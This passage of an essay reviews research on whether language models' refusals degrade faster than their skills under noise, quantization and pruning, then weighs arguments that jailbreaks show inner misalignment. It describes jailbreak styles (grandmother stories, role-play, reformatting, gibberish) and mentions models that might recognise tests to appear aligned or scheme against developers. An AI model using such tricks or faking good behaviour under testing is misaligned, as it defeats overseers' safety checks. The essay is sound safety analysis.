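They then gave the model harmful instructions twelve times at each noise level and had Llama Guard 2 judge the answers. Harmful output rose from 1 to 31 percent in Llama-3.1 8B, from 5 to 31 percent in Gemma 2B and from 2 to 16 percent in Gemma-2 27B. In Yi 1.5 6B, which gave harmful answers 30 percent of the time without noise, it rose only to 35 percent.

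Qwen2.5 7B was the exception. At every noise level Shahani and Scheutz tried, it either refused coherently or produced gibberish or nothing. They suggest that its developers built safety in more deeply, through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness. That may be right, but results from one model aren't enough to establish it.

Shahani and Scheutz added random noise, but they chose the noise levels for each model, looking for ones that changed the harmfulness score significantly while leaving the text readable. If noise ruined a model's language before its refusals, they would find no suitable level, as happened with Qwen2.5. This selection resembles the way attackers discard jailbreaks that ruin the answer. The other models refused less over a range of noise levels while still writing readable text, but readable text is a low standard of capability.

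The evidence on harder tasks supports the asymmetry claim less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes step-by-step reasoning as "largely intact" under noise. The test behind this used 15 competition maths problems and a Llama 3.1 8B model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. This model gave harmful answers 71 percent of the time without noise, so it was no use for testing refusals. The table compares this model's maths results with the harmful output of the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B chat model at the same noise levels.

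| Noise level σ | Maths problems solved out of 15 (R1-trained Llama) | Harmful output (ordinary Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0% |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 0.008 | 0.8 | 8.8% |
| 0.009 | 1.4 | 21.6% |

At the lowest of these noise levels, the maths score fell by more than half while harmful output barely changed. The two models have different weights, so this isn't a true paired test, and 15 problems is a very small sample. Long solutions also give noise more chances to cause a mistake than short refusals do. Still, these results don't suggest that refusals fail before reasoning does.

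Shahani and Scheutz also fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2B on school maths, some for much longer than others. Under heavy noise, all the versions scored similarly, so the extra training gave no lasting protection. This suggests that refusals may be weak because noise easily disrupts whatever a model learns late in training, whether a safety rule or a way of doing sums. To test this alternative explanation, researchers could teach one model a new skill and a new refusal rule in the same round of fine-tuning, and then add noise.

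### One damaged model, two tests

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the same damaged models for both capability and safety. They measured average accuracy on 11 standard tasks and counted harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, a common safety benchmark. They counted harmful answers in three ways: with HarmBench's own judge, with Llama Guard 3, and by checking whether the answer opened with a typical refusal phrase. The table includes results at the strongest noise they applied to each original model.

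| Model and disturbance | Task accuracy | Harmful: HarmBench judge | Harmful: Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undisturbed | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |
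| Qwen2-7B, undisturbed | 68.4% | 29.7% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 66.2% | 27.7% | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 31.3% | 0.0% | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| Weight noise | 59.6% | 24.9% | 39.0% | 39.9% |
| Activation noise | 57.0% | 33.9% | 39.9% | 42.8% |

When Llama's weights were rounded to 4 bits, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points and its harmful answers roughly doubled, as the asymmetry claim predicts. Safety fell more than capability in percentage points, as a share of the baseline and in log-odds, so this result, unusually, doesn't depend on the choice of unit. But the same kind of rounding lowered Qwen2's accuracy by 2.2 points and left its harmful answers unchanged or slightly rarer.

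Under heavier damage, the comparison depends on the method used to judge whether answers are harmful. In the extreme case, Qwen2 with 4-bit weights and activations could no longer predict ordinary text. The three methods score nonsense differently, so their estimates of its rate of harmful answers were 0, 72 and 100 percent.

This broken model's accuracy of 31.3 percent is probably close to chance on the 11 tasks. If so, the weight noise removed about 22 percent of Llama's above-chance accuracy. It reduced the number of safe answers by 7 to 17 percent, depending on the judge. The noise therefore reduced capability proportionally more than safety, although harmful answers became 1.6 to 2.7 times as common.

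### Shifts and churn

A single rounded copy of a model is weak evidence about quantization in general, because it contains only one pattern of errors. Kaya's study, which addresses this problem, compares the original versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters, with 4-bit and 8-bit copies. Kaya pre-registered the study, fixing the main tests before collecting their data, but the record is in a private repository rather than a public registry.

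Each copy answered the same prompts as its original. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the original gives a harmful reply, c the number on which only the copy does, and N the total. The two main measures are

shift = (c − b) / N

churn = (c + b) / N

In one test of Qwen2.5-3B, b was 33, c was 68 and N was 562. The shift was therefore 6.2 percentage points, and the churn, the share of prompts whose label changed, was 18 percent.

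High churn doesn't mean compression has made a model less safe. The 8-bit copies assigned almost the same probabilities to ordinary text as the originals did, but their labels still changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts. Kaya attributes this to near-ties between possible next words, where a tiny change in the weights can change which word is chosen and therefore the rest of the reply. The label changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, leaving net shifts of +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points. Kaya uses the 8-bit copies as a null, a baseline for how much the results vary when nothing important has changed.

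A small shift doesn't prove that two models behave alike either, since the test may be too small to detect a difference. Kaya therefore called two versions equivalent only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the shift fell within an equivalence margin of 5 points in either direction.

### Two models that moved in opposite directions

In the test that produced those figures, Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave a harmful continuation 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. This 6.2-point shift is much larger than chance would explain. Based on labels written by a person, the shift was 19.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

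The human figure is so much higher partly because Kaya limited replies to 128 tokens. When the limit cut off a reply just as it started to comply, the automated judge often marked it as harmless, while Kaya labelled it harmful. Kaya was the only labeller, but didn't know which version had produced each reply. The evidence that Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful in this test is stronger than the evidence for how much. The larger Qwen model went straight from refusals to gibberish under noise, so resistance to one kind of disturbance may not carry over to another.

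According to the judge's labels, the other two models were equivalent to their originals after a forced start. The human labels showed no significant shift for either model, but were too imprecise to establish equivalence.

In a different test, Llama-3.2-3B received jailbreaks with no opening words supplied for its reply. The original model complied with 45.0 percent of 400 jailbreaks and the 4-bit copy with 34.8 percent, a drop of 10.3 points. Kaya had seen a similar drop on an earlier set of 200 prompts and predicted the direction before running the larger test. Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

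The 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2 percent compared with 9.5 percent, although Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance. In log-odds, non-compliance rose by 0.43 on the harmful requests and refusals rose by 0.54 on the harmless ones. The 4-bit copy seems less likely to answer anything that looks like a jailbreak, with no clear improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it would be a mistake to call it safer.

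### Fake rounding errors

The next experiment tested whether any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. Kaya calculated the rounding error E, which is the rounded weights minus the original weights W, and used it to make other damaged copies of the model. In separate copies, Kaya flipped the sign of the error to give W − E, shuffled the errors within small groups of weights so that they fell on different weights, and replaced the errors with Gaussian noise of matching size. Kaya also made copies with half and twice the real error.

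| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start: shift in harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks: shift in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Error with its sign flipped | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

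The six random copies averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both indistinguishable from zero. The real error had a larger effect, which grew roughly in proportion to the error's size and appeared to reverse when Kaya flipped its sign. If any disturbance to the weights made refusals collapse, all of these copies should have become more harmful. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift comes from the specific pattern of rounding.

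The conclusion is more secure for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled copies shifted by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, so Llama may also have a general tendency to comply less when disturbed. Neither sign-flipped copy differed significantly from its original, though both clearly differed from the real 4-bit copy. Six random copies per model give only a rough idea of the effect of random damage.

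Kaya's results with random copies probably differ from those of the noise studies, in which harmful output usually rose, because Kaya used less noise. Kaya matched the noise to 4-bit rounding, which is fairly gentle, whereas Shahani and Scheutz increased it until the harmfulness score changed. Kaya also cites Peng and colleagues, who found that random changes to the weights, up to a certain size, leave average safety intact.

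Other ways of rounding the same models gave different results. AWQ, which uses sample text to choose the rounded values, reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). Q4_K_M, a format used by the program llama.cpp, shifted neither model significantly. Kaya reports that Kadadekar's audit found a similar spread, with refusal rates changing by up to 57 points in some compressed copies but by no more than 3 in any Q4_K_M copy.

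Kaya also looked for a cause in the models' activations, where earlier research had found a single direction that controls refusal. The real rounding error moved both models along this direction as expected. But several other copies moved almost as far without any change in behaviour, so Kaya couldn't use the measurement to predict which copies would behave differently.

### Likelihood is a thin measure of capability

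Kaya measured capability by likelihood, the probability a copy assigns to the original model's own replies to 200 harmless prompts. Loss of likelihood didn't predict the shifts. At 4 bits, Llama lost the least of the three models, 0.038 nats per token (a nat is a logarithmic unit of probability), but had the largest shift on jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.144 nats in the default format and 0.265 in another 4-bit format, MXFP4, which caused no shift after a forced start. Llama with half the real error lost 0.005 nats but was 5.8 points less compliant.

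The number of bits per weight didn't predict the shifts either. Q4_K_M and one of Kaya's other formats both use 5 bits per weight, counting the extra numbers needed for decoding. The other format raised Qwen2.5-3B's harmfulness by 4.1 points, while Q4_K_M lowered it by 1.2.

These results show that a likelihood check can miss a change in refusals, but they don't show that refusals are more fragile than skills. Kaya did not test maths or knowledge, and likelihood might miss a change in arithmetic just as easily. Running school maths problems on the same copies, with the same measures of shift and churn, would allow a direct comparison with refusals.

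Such a test could make safety look more robust than it is. Random damage can push refusals up or down, because a model can both refuse and comply fluently, but it will rarely improve the model's maths, because there are far more wrong answers than right ones. Averaged over many randomly damaged copies, shifts in refusals could cancel out while losses in maths would not. Counting wrong refusals as well as wrong compliance, on matched harmful and harmless requests, would reduce this problem.

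### Removing whole blocks

Pruning causes much heavier damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed entire blocks, the stacked processing layers of a language model, from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They chose the blocks that changed their input least on sample texts that included both refusals and maths. Including refusals makes the method less likely to have favoured capability from the start.

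After pruning, refusals of unsafe prompts fell from between 66 and 97 percent, depending on the model, to between 29 and 51 percent. The same models also almost entirely lost the ability to do maths and to call functions (use a software tool with the right name and inputs), so the damage went beyond safety. The table gives the share of each original score that remained, corrected for chance in the case of safety and knowledge.

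| Model | Blocks removed | Function calling | Maths | Knowledge | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0% | 7% | −5% | 43% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5% | 6% | 68% | 33% | 29% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4% | 2% | 9% | 66% | 64% |

The safety score here averages the rates of refusing unsafe prompts and complying with harmless ones, so a model that ignores the content of requests scores 50 percent. Before correcting for this chance level, the models appear to keep 75 to 85 percent of their safety. The corrected figure is 29 to 64 percent, still far more than they keep of their maths ability. Three of the four models kept nearly the same share of their safety as of their ability to follow instructions.

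Refusing is also an easier task. Dhoka and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if one of 27 phrases appeared in its first 300 characters, whereas solving a maths problem takes a chain of correct steps. The knowledge test is closer to refusal in length, because the model only has to favour the right letter. Llama and OLMo scored barely above chance on it even before pruning, so only Qwen and SmolLM2 are informative. Qwen kept more of its safety than its knowledge, and SmolLM2 did the opposite.

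Part of the fall in refusals may also be due to the model answering with nonsense, since Dhoka and colleagues didn't check whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful. Harmful help could have increased much less than refusals fell.

The order in which these disturbances damage safety and capability varies. When Liu and colleagues rounded the models' weights, Llama-3-8B's refusals weakened well before its general accuracy did, but Qwen2's didn't. Gentle disturbances seem to make refusals more or less frequent depending on the exact errors they introduce. Heavy ones damage almost everything, usually starting with skills that require many correct steps in a row.

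### From small models to large ones

Apart from Gemma-2 27B, every model in these studies has 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the studies that measured both safety and task accuracy in the same damaged model used none larger than 8 billion. Shahani and Scheutz found no consistent link between size and resistance to noise, but their noise levels aren't comparable between models. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 for Gemma-2 27B and 0.0035 for Qwen2 7B, and the same amount of noise has less effect on a model with larger activations. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their activation tests by scaling the noise to the activations.

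Tests on small models may also overstate how quickly capability fails. Removing two blocks takes out an eighth of Llama-3.2-1B's 16, but would take out only a fortieth of an 80-block model's. Llama-3.2-1B also solved fewer than half of the school maths problems before pruning, so slight damage would probably be enough to make it fail many of those it had solved. A large model could tolerate more damage before failing at either maths or refusal, and these studies don't show which would gain more.

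Kaya's results make it even harder to generalise from small models. Two 4-bit copies of the same 3-billion-parameter model can behave differently, so one copy is a poor guide to another, let alone to a model a hundred times the size. A useful test on a large model would need many random disturbances at several strengths, and every damaged copy would have to answer maths problems and matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Only the developer of a closed model such as Claude could run this test, because nobody else can change the weights.

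## What a robustness gap would show about alignment

Even if a fair test found that safety behaviour fails sooner than capability, it would be unclear what this meant for alignment, because a refusal can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's goals. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, is the most direct attempt to connect such a gap to alignment. Inner misalignment means, roughly, that a model has learned a different aim from the one its training rewarded.

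The essay argues against optimists who expect capable models to pick up human values almost automatically, because they think those values are simple and appear throughout the training data. Some researchers have become much less worried about alignment. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

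The argument from jailbreaks goes like this:

1. The rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm is simple and common in the training data.
2. The model knows the rule, and apparently still knows it while jailbroken.
3. Training rewarded the right behaviour, since no annotator marked instructions for making a nerve agent as a good answer.
4. Models nevertheless break the rule after cheap changes, such as a translation or a different file format.
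5. So the model has learned narrower habits that produce refusals on requests like those in training, and has not adopted the rule itself.

The argument covers only flagrant requests, which avoids the problem OpenAI had with misuse requests that its policies might have allowed. But the third step is weaker for disguised requests than for plain ones. Companies also train models to translate, write fiction and play roles, so a harmful request inside a story brings two trained behaviours into conflict. Whether the fourth step holds depends on the model and the date. GPT-6 Astra, for example, withstood nearly all of a set of biology jailbreaks that usually worked on an earlier OpenAI model.

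### What counts as inner misalignment

Part of the disagreement is about the definition. *Inner Alignment*, a reference page on the same forum, uses a narrow definition that goes back to a paper by Hubinger and colleagues. It applies only to trained systems that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search for ways to achieve some objective. Such a system is inner aligned if its objective matches the one used in training. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproduction, but people pursue the pleasure of sex and use birth control. Jailbreaks are weak evidence of inner misalignment in this sense, because a model can answer a disguised request without pursuing any objective of its own.

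When the essay's author defended it in the comments, he or she cited a paper that uses a much broader definition. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, compare a trained model with the best possible model for the same objective. If L measures how badly a model meets that objective in real use, then

L(trained model) − L(best possible model) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

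Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best fit to the data. Estimation error arises because the data differ from the world, and approximation error because the network can't represent the ideal solution exactly. Maier and colleagues argue that none of the three is ever zero in practice, so some gap remains even if the developers specify the objective perfectly. They note that researchers sometimes call this gap inner misalignment.

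On that definition, every jailbreak is evidence of inner misalignment, but so is every misclassified photograph and every arithmetic error, so the definition can't support a contrast between safety and capability. The essay needs an intermediate definition, covering models that learned the wrong rule but were competent enough to follow the right one, so its argument depends heavily on whether the model knows what it is doing.

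### Does a jailbroken model know the request is harmful?

The author treats jailbreaks as more than a robustness failure because models "seem to know the rule and break it anyway". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this by looking at activations in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones to get a "harmfulness direction", and found a different direction for refusal.

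To check that the two directions do different things, the researchers gave the models harmless prompts and asked whether each could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, whereas pushing them along the refusal direction left it at no. This is what one would expect if the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the judgement of harm.

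Zhao and colleagues then found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely in place. *HARC* (2026) describes a similar split. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports that models under role-play still represent the harm in a request, but that this representation has less influence where the answer begins.

Older evidence points the other way. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), successful jailbreaks made most of the models represent the request as less harmful. The effect was strongest in Vicuna 13B and much weaker in MPT 7B. So whether a jailbroken model "knows" that a request is harmful probably depends on the model and the jailbreak. The word "knows" may also claim too much, since a system can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without knowing that anything is wrong.

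The essay's conclusion about narrow habits has better support. When Zhao and colleagues changed only the formatting around plain harmful requests, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 96.0 to 58.9 percent. A model that had fully adopted the rule should refuse such requests however they are formatted. A fair comparison would also need the model's maths scores under the same formatting changes, since those shouldn't affect a model that can do maths either.

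### Deceived models

A pharmacist who hands over morphine for a perfectly forged prescription still cares about the rules but falsely believes the prescription is real. Some readers of the jailbreaking essay think many jailbreaks work this way, and one compares them to *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys a planet because he thinks he is playing a simulation.

Another commenter illustrates the point with a once-famous jailbreak in which the user claims to miss a dead grandmother who used to recite a dangerous recipe. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, so repeating it would do little harm and might bring some comfort. On this view, the model has sound moral judgement but is terrible at judging facts, which is a failure of capability. The commenter adds that such excuses would be useless against a model with no moral sense, because they work by offering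 a moral reason.

In the main answer in the discussion, a commenter who defends the essay argues that we would call a person unethical if someone could talk them into a murder without threats or rewards, even though they were fully aware that it was wrong. The commenter thinks that most jailbreaks don't rely on a false belief, and points to strings of gibberish, which contain no story to believe. A translated request doesn't contain a lie either.

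Both kinds of jailbreak exist, so the disagreement is partly about how common each is. The first commenter suggests counting them in collections of jailbreaks that people have used. Testers could also try stories that would justify an answer if they were true, and compare them with stories of the same length that wouldn't. If only the justifying stories worked, that would favour the deception account. If both worked equally well, the moral content of the story would make no difference.

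Even if deception explains many cases, this only partly supports the optimists' view. A model that anyone can fool with a story about a grandmother is still unsafe. But the remedy would be better judgement about facts, which might improve as models become more capable.

### Models playing a character

One commenter objects to treating a language model as a single agent, because a model can simulate many characters, each with its own preferences. Companies train the model to play a helpful and harmless assistant, and some jailbreaks work by getting it to play a different character. The assistant character may still be well aligned when this happens. On this view, alignment can vary from one character to another, so there is no single answer to whether the whole model is aligned.

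In reply, the author accepts much of this view but says the safety of the model as a whole is what matters. The author divides the optimistic view into two predictions: that developers can easily train a well-aligned persona, and that they can easily make it dominate, even when users try realistic tricks. Jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second prediction but weaker evidence against the first, since some work without changing the persona. The commenter agrees about the second prediction and mentions recent work on keeping models in their default persona.

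Holding a model responsible for everything its characters say seems right for safety, because instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous whichever character gives them. This standard is less helpful for comparing safety with capability, because the comparison should apply it to both. If a model plays a lazy pupil and answers 5 to 2 + 2, the standard counts that as a failure of the model's arithmetic, but few people would conclude that its arithmetic is fragile.

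### Bad inputs that are expensive to find

One commenter in the discussion first took a mathematical proof by Yotam Wolf and colleagues to show that if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, a suitable prompt can make that behaviour almost certain. After rereading the paper, the commenter withdrew this claim and said the result was more complicated.

Another participant replies that the existence of a bad input is little evidence that anyone can find it. The password to an account would let a stranger in, but a password of 12 random lower-case letters has about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ possible values, so an attacker who makes a billion guesses a second needs about three years to try them all. By this standard, a model can be safe despite having bad inputs, as long as finding one takes more resources than attackers have.

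This reply defeats any argument that rests only on the existence of jailbreaks, but the essay's argument rests on how little effort they take. Its author says that people jailbreak new models within a couple of days of release. Even when o1-preview reasoned the most, OpenAI's human testers needed fewer than 25 attempts per success on average, far fewer than guessing a password would take. If the effort required keeps rising, the essay's evidence will weaken. The author allows for this only in part, writing in a footnote that an end to jailbreaks would be weak evidence that alignment is easy, because success after years of trial and error differs from easy success.

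### Reliability and willingness

There is also a dispute about whether the contrast between safety and capability makes sense. The computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that "safety and alignment are AI capabilities". He wants models to comply reasonably with written specifications, and he measures reliability by the number of nines in the success rate. Commercial aviation, with about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, has seven nines (99.99999 percent). On this view, a model that refuses 99.999 percent of dangerous requests is more skilled than one that refuses 99 percent.

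The usual objection is that following a rule takes a propensity to follow it as well as the ability. Almost every pharmacist can refuse to sell morphine without a prescription, and one who sells it for cash doesn't lack that ability. Similarly, a test of refusals partly measures whether a model tries to refuse.

To follow rules very reliably, a model must both recognise disguised requests that break them and be disposed to refuse. Testers could tell which is missing by giving the model the same disguised requests twice, once to answer and once only to classify as breaking the rules or not. If it classified 99 percent correctly but complied with 20 percent, poor recognition couldn't explain most of the failures. This wouldn't be conclusive, because a model may recognise a violation more easily when asked about it.

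High reliability is also hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails on fewer than one request in 100,000, testers would need to run about 300,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure. That result would cover only requests like those in the sample, and an attacker would choose different ones.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, argues in *the special case fallacy* that even if safety is a kind of capability, work on capability need not help safety. By analogy, going to the moon is a special case of getting far from the earth, and a ladder gets you further from the earth, but building ladders is not a sensible way to reach the moon. He adds that average-case and worst-case performance compete for the same resources. A network can store more concepts by letting their representations overlap, which improves its average performance, but the overlaps cause interference that an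 attacker can exploit.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that robustness and capability compete. When Google DeepMind trained a PaLM 2 model to resist misleading arithmetic, it became much worse at copying text. But OpenAI's reasoning models resisted many attacks better when they reasoned for longer, which also improves their performance on ordinary tasks. So the competition may be strongest when a network of fixed size has to learn both, and weaker when it can use more computation on each answer.

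Gao's point also suggests another explanation for a gap between safety and capability scores. If developers train mainly for good average performance, every behaviour should have terrible worst cases, including skills that nobody has attacked. The failures of superhuman Go programs fit this explanation. If it is right, attacking safety behaviour and capabilities in the same way should shrink the gap.

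One reader replied to Gao that a simpler objection is enough, namely that making a system better at achieving arbitrary goals won't make it safe unless someone also steers it towards good ones. This objection is about which goals a system pursues, and robustness scores measure that only indirectly.

### Three claims that a gap might support

People who say that safety is more fragile than capability may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

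| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety behaviour is less robust to attackers | One attacker breaks refusals with less effort than it takes to break skills in the same model | A better search on the safety side, or a judge that miscounts harm |
| Safety behaviour transfers less far to new situations | Refusals suffer more than skills under ordinary changes that testers fixed in advance | Translation errors, or less practice at refusing than at the skill |
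| A competent system would pursue wrong goals | The system works skilfully towards the same unwanted end in many situations, without anyone asking it to | Obedience to a user, confusion or a false belief |

A robustness gap under attack doesn't show that there is one in new situations. Suppose one ordinary request in ten million gets past a model's refusals. Someone who sends a thousand ordinary requests has a 0.01 percent chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker with a good search method might find one in an afternoon.

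In *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, Jacob Pfau distinguishes two kinds of attack. One exploits how a model processes information, for example with optimised gibberish. The other exploits cases where training didn't settle what the model should do, such as a dangerous request from someone who claims to be acting under a threat. Pfau expects more data and ordinary training to steadily improve behaviour in the unsettled cases, but is less sure that they will help against attacks on the model's processing.

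We can learn much about transfer only from the unsettled cases. Gibberish that disrupts a model's processing may impair its arithmetic as easily as its refusals, and ordinary users will never type it. But a model might someday encounter a user who is being threatened.

It is harder to infer from a robustness gap that a model has the wrong goals. A model that fails to refuse lacks a restraint, but that doesn't show it has a goal of its own. Jailbroken chatbots generally do what the user wants, which looks more like excessive obedience than a hidden plan. Similarly, a pharmacist who forgets to ask for a prescription in a new country is dangerous, but her mistake isn't evidence that she means to sell drugs illegally.

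OpenAI's replay of coding tasks from its own staff is closer to the right kind of evidence, because nobody asked Astra to misbehave and a monitor still flagged a few of its actions. But isolated bad actions don't show that the model has a goal. To show that, testers would need to find that the actions served the same end, and that the model found new ways to reach it when someone blocked the old ones.

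A system could also have the wrong goals without showing a robustness gap. If it could recognise a test and wanted to be deployed, it might refuse every harmful request and do every sum correctly. Perfect robustness scores would therefore not rule out what Soares fears.

### Why mistakes might correct themselves and aims might not

The argument for the largest step is that, after training, a system still gets feedback that corrects its mistakes but not its aims. Suppose the pharmacist has learned a wrong conversion between two units. Her stock won't match her records, a doctor will ring to complain, and she will look for the error because it gets in the way of whatever she wants to do.

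Now suppose she has learned that her job is to please customers, when her employer meant her to look after their health. The two aims led to the same behaviour during her training. When they call for different behaviour, her stock still matches her records and her customers are delighted. If she reflects on her aim, she will judge it by the values she already has, so she may see nothing to correct, and greater skill will make her better at pleasing people.

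If AI systems work the same way, a capable one will repair small flaws in its skills, but not in its aims, as it enters new situations. This would produce the gap that Soares predicted even if no one attacked the system. The gap would also become more serious as systems improve, which is the opposite of what the optimists expect.

This argument has two weaknesses. People also give feedback about aims, through complaints, audits and retraining, and a system that wanted to do what its developers intended would look for that feedback. The reply is that developers first have to give the system that desire, and that their supervision has to keep working once the system is good at appearing well behaved.

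Feedback from the world also corrects only mistakes that have visible consequences, so a skill can contain a disastrous flaw for years. KataGo played enormous numbers of games against itself without learning to defend against the ring attack, because the attack hardly ever came up in those games.

Most jailbreak experiments do little to test the argument from feedback, because they end after one answer, before either kind of error can have consequences. A better test would be to follow an agent through a long task. Testers could train one small mistake into a method the agent uses and another into its understanding of what the task is for, check that both do equal damage at the start, and see which one the agent corrects without help. If it fixed the method but kept the wrong purpose, that would be better evidence for Soares's view than many more jailbreaks.

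### When unequal testing makes sense

A company can have good reasons to attack refusals more than arithmetic even if the two are equally fragile. A simple way to see this is

expected loss = number of opportunities × failure rate × cost of each failure

A company might sensibly spend most of its testing effort on the behaviour that fails less often, if each failure does enough damage. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that users ask a model for a million sums a day, 1 percent of the answers are wrong, and each error costs a dollar to find and fix. The expected loss is $10,000 a day. Suppose the model also gets ten requests a day from people capable of carrying out an attack, it helps with 0.1 percent of them, and each answer that helps causes a billion dollars of damage. The expected loss from those requests is $10 million a day, although the failure rate is ten times lower.

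The formula also treats the failure rate as fixed, but an attacker who finds one weak phrasing can use it every time and post it online. Ordinary users doing arithmetic have no reason to look for a layout that produces a wrong answer, so the average failure rate is the right measure for them.

Barak argues for putting detection ahead of prevention, because someone who wants a dangerous answer has to get past prevention only once but has to avoid detection on every attempt. If a monitor has an independent 5 percent chance of catching each attempt, an attacker who needs 20 attempts has only a 36 percent chance of going undetected. A safety test that reports only the final success rate leaves out this protection.

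More intensive safety testing can also focus on the wrong risks. In the discussion below *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a commenter says that misuse through a public interface is a tiny fraction of the risk from powerful AI, and worries more about AI systems that scheme against their developers. On that view, companies could spend 200,000 chip-hours testing for jailbreaks and still neglect the larger danger.

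The case for testing safety behaviour harder than capability depends on the stakes and the attackers, so it also applies to some capabilities. Barak expects attacks on agents to move from academic papers into the real world, because agents take in material from several parties with conflicting interests. If a company lets an agent add up invoices and pay them, a dishonest supplier has a reason to search for an invoice layout that makes the agent add wrongly. The company should test the agent's arithmetic against attacks as hard as it tests the agent's refusals.
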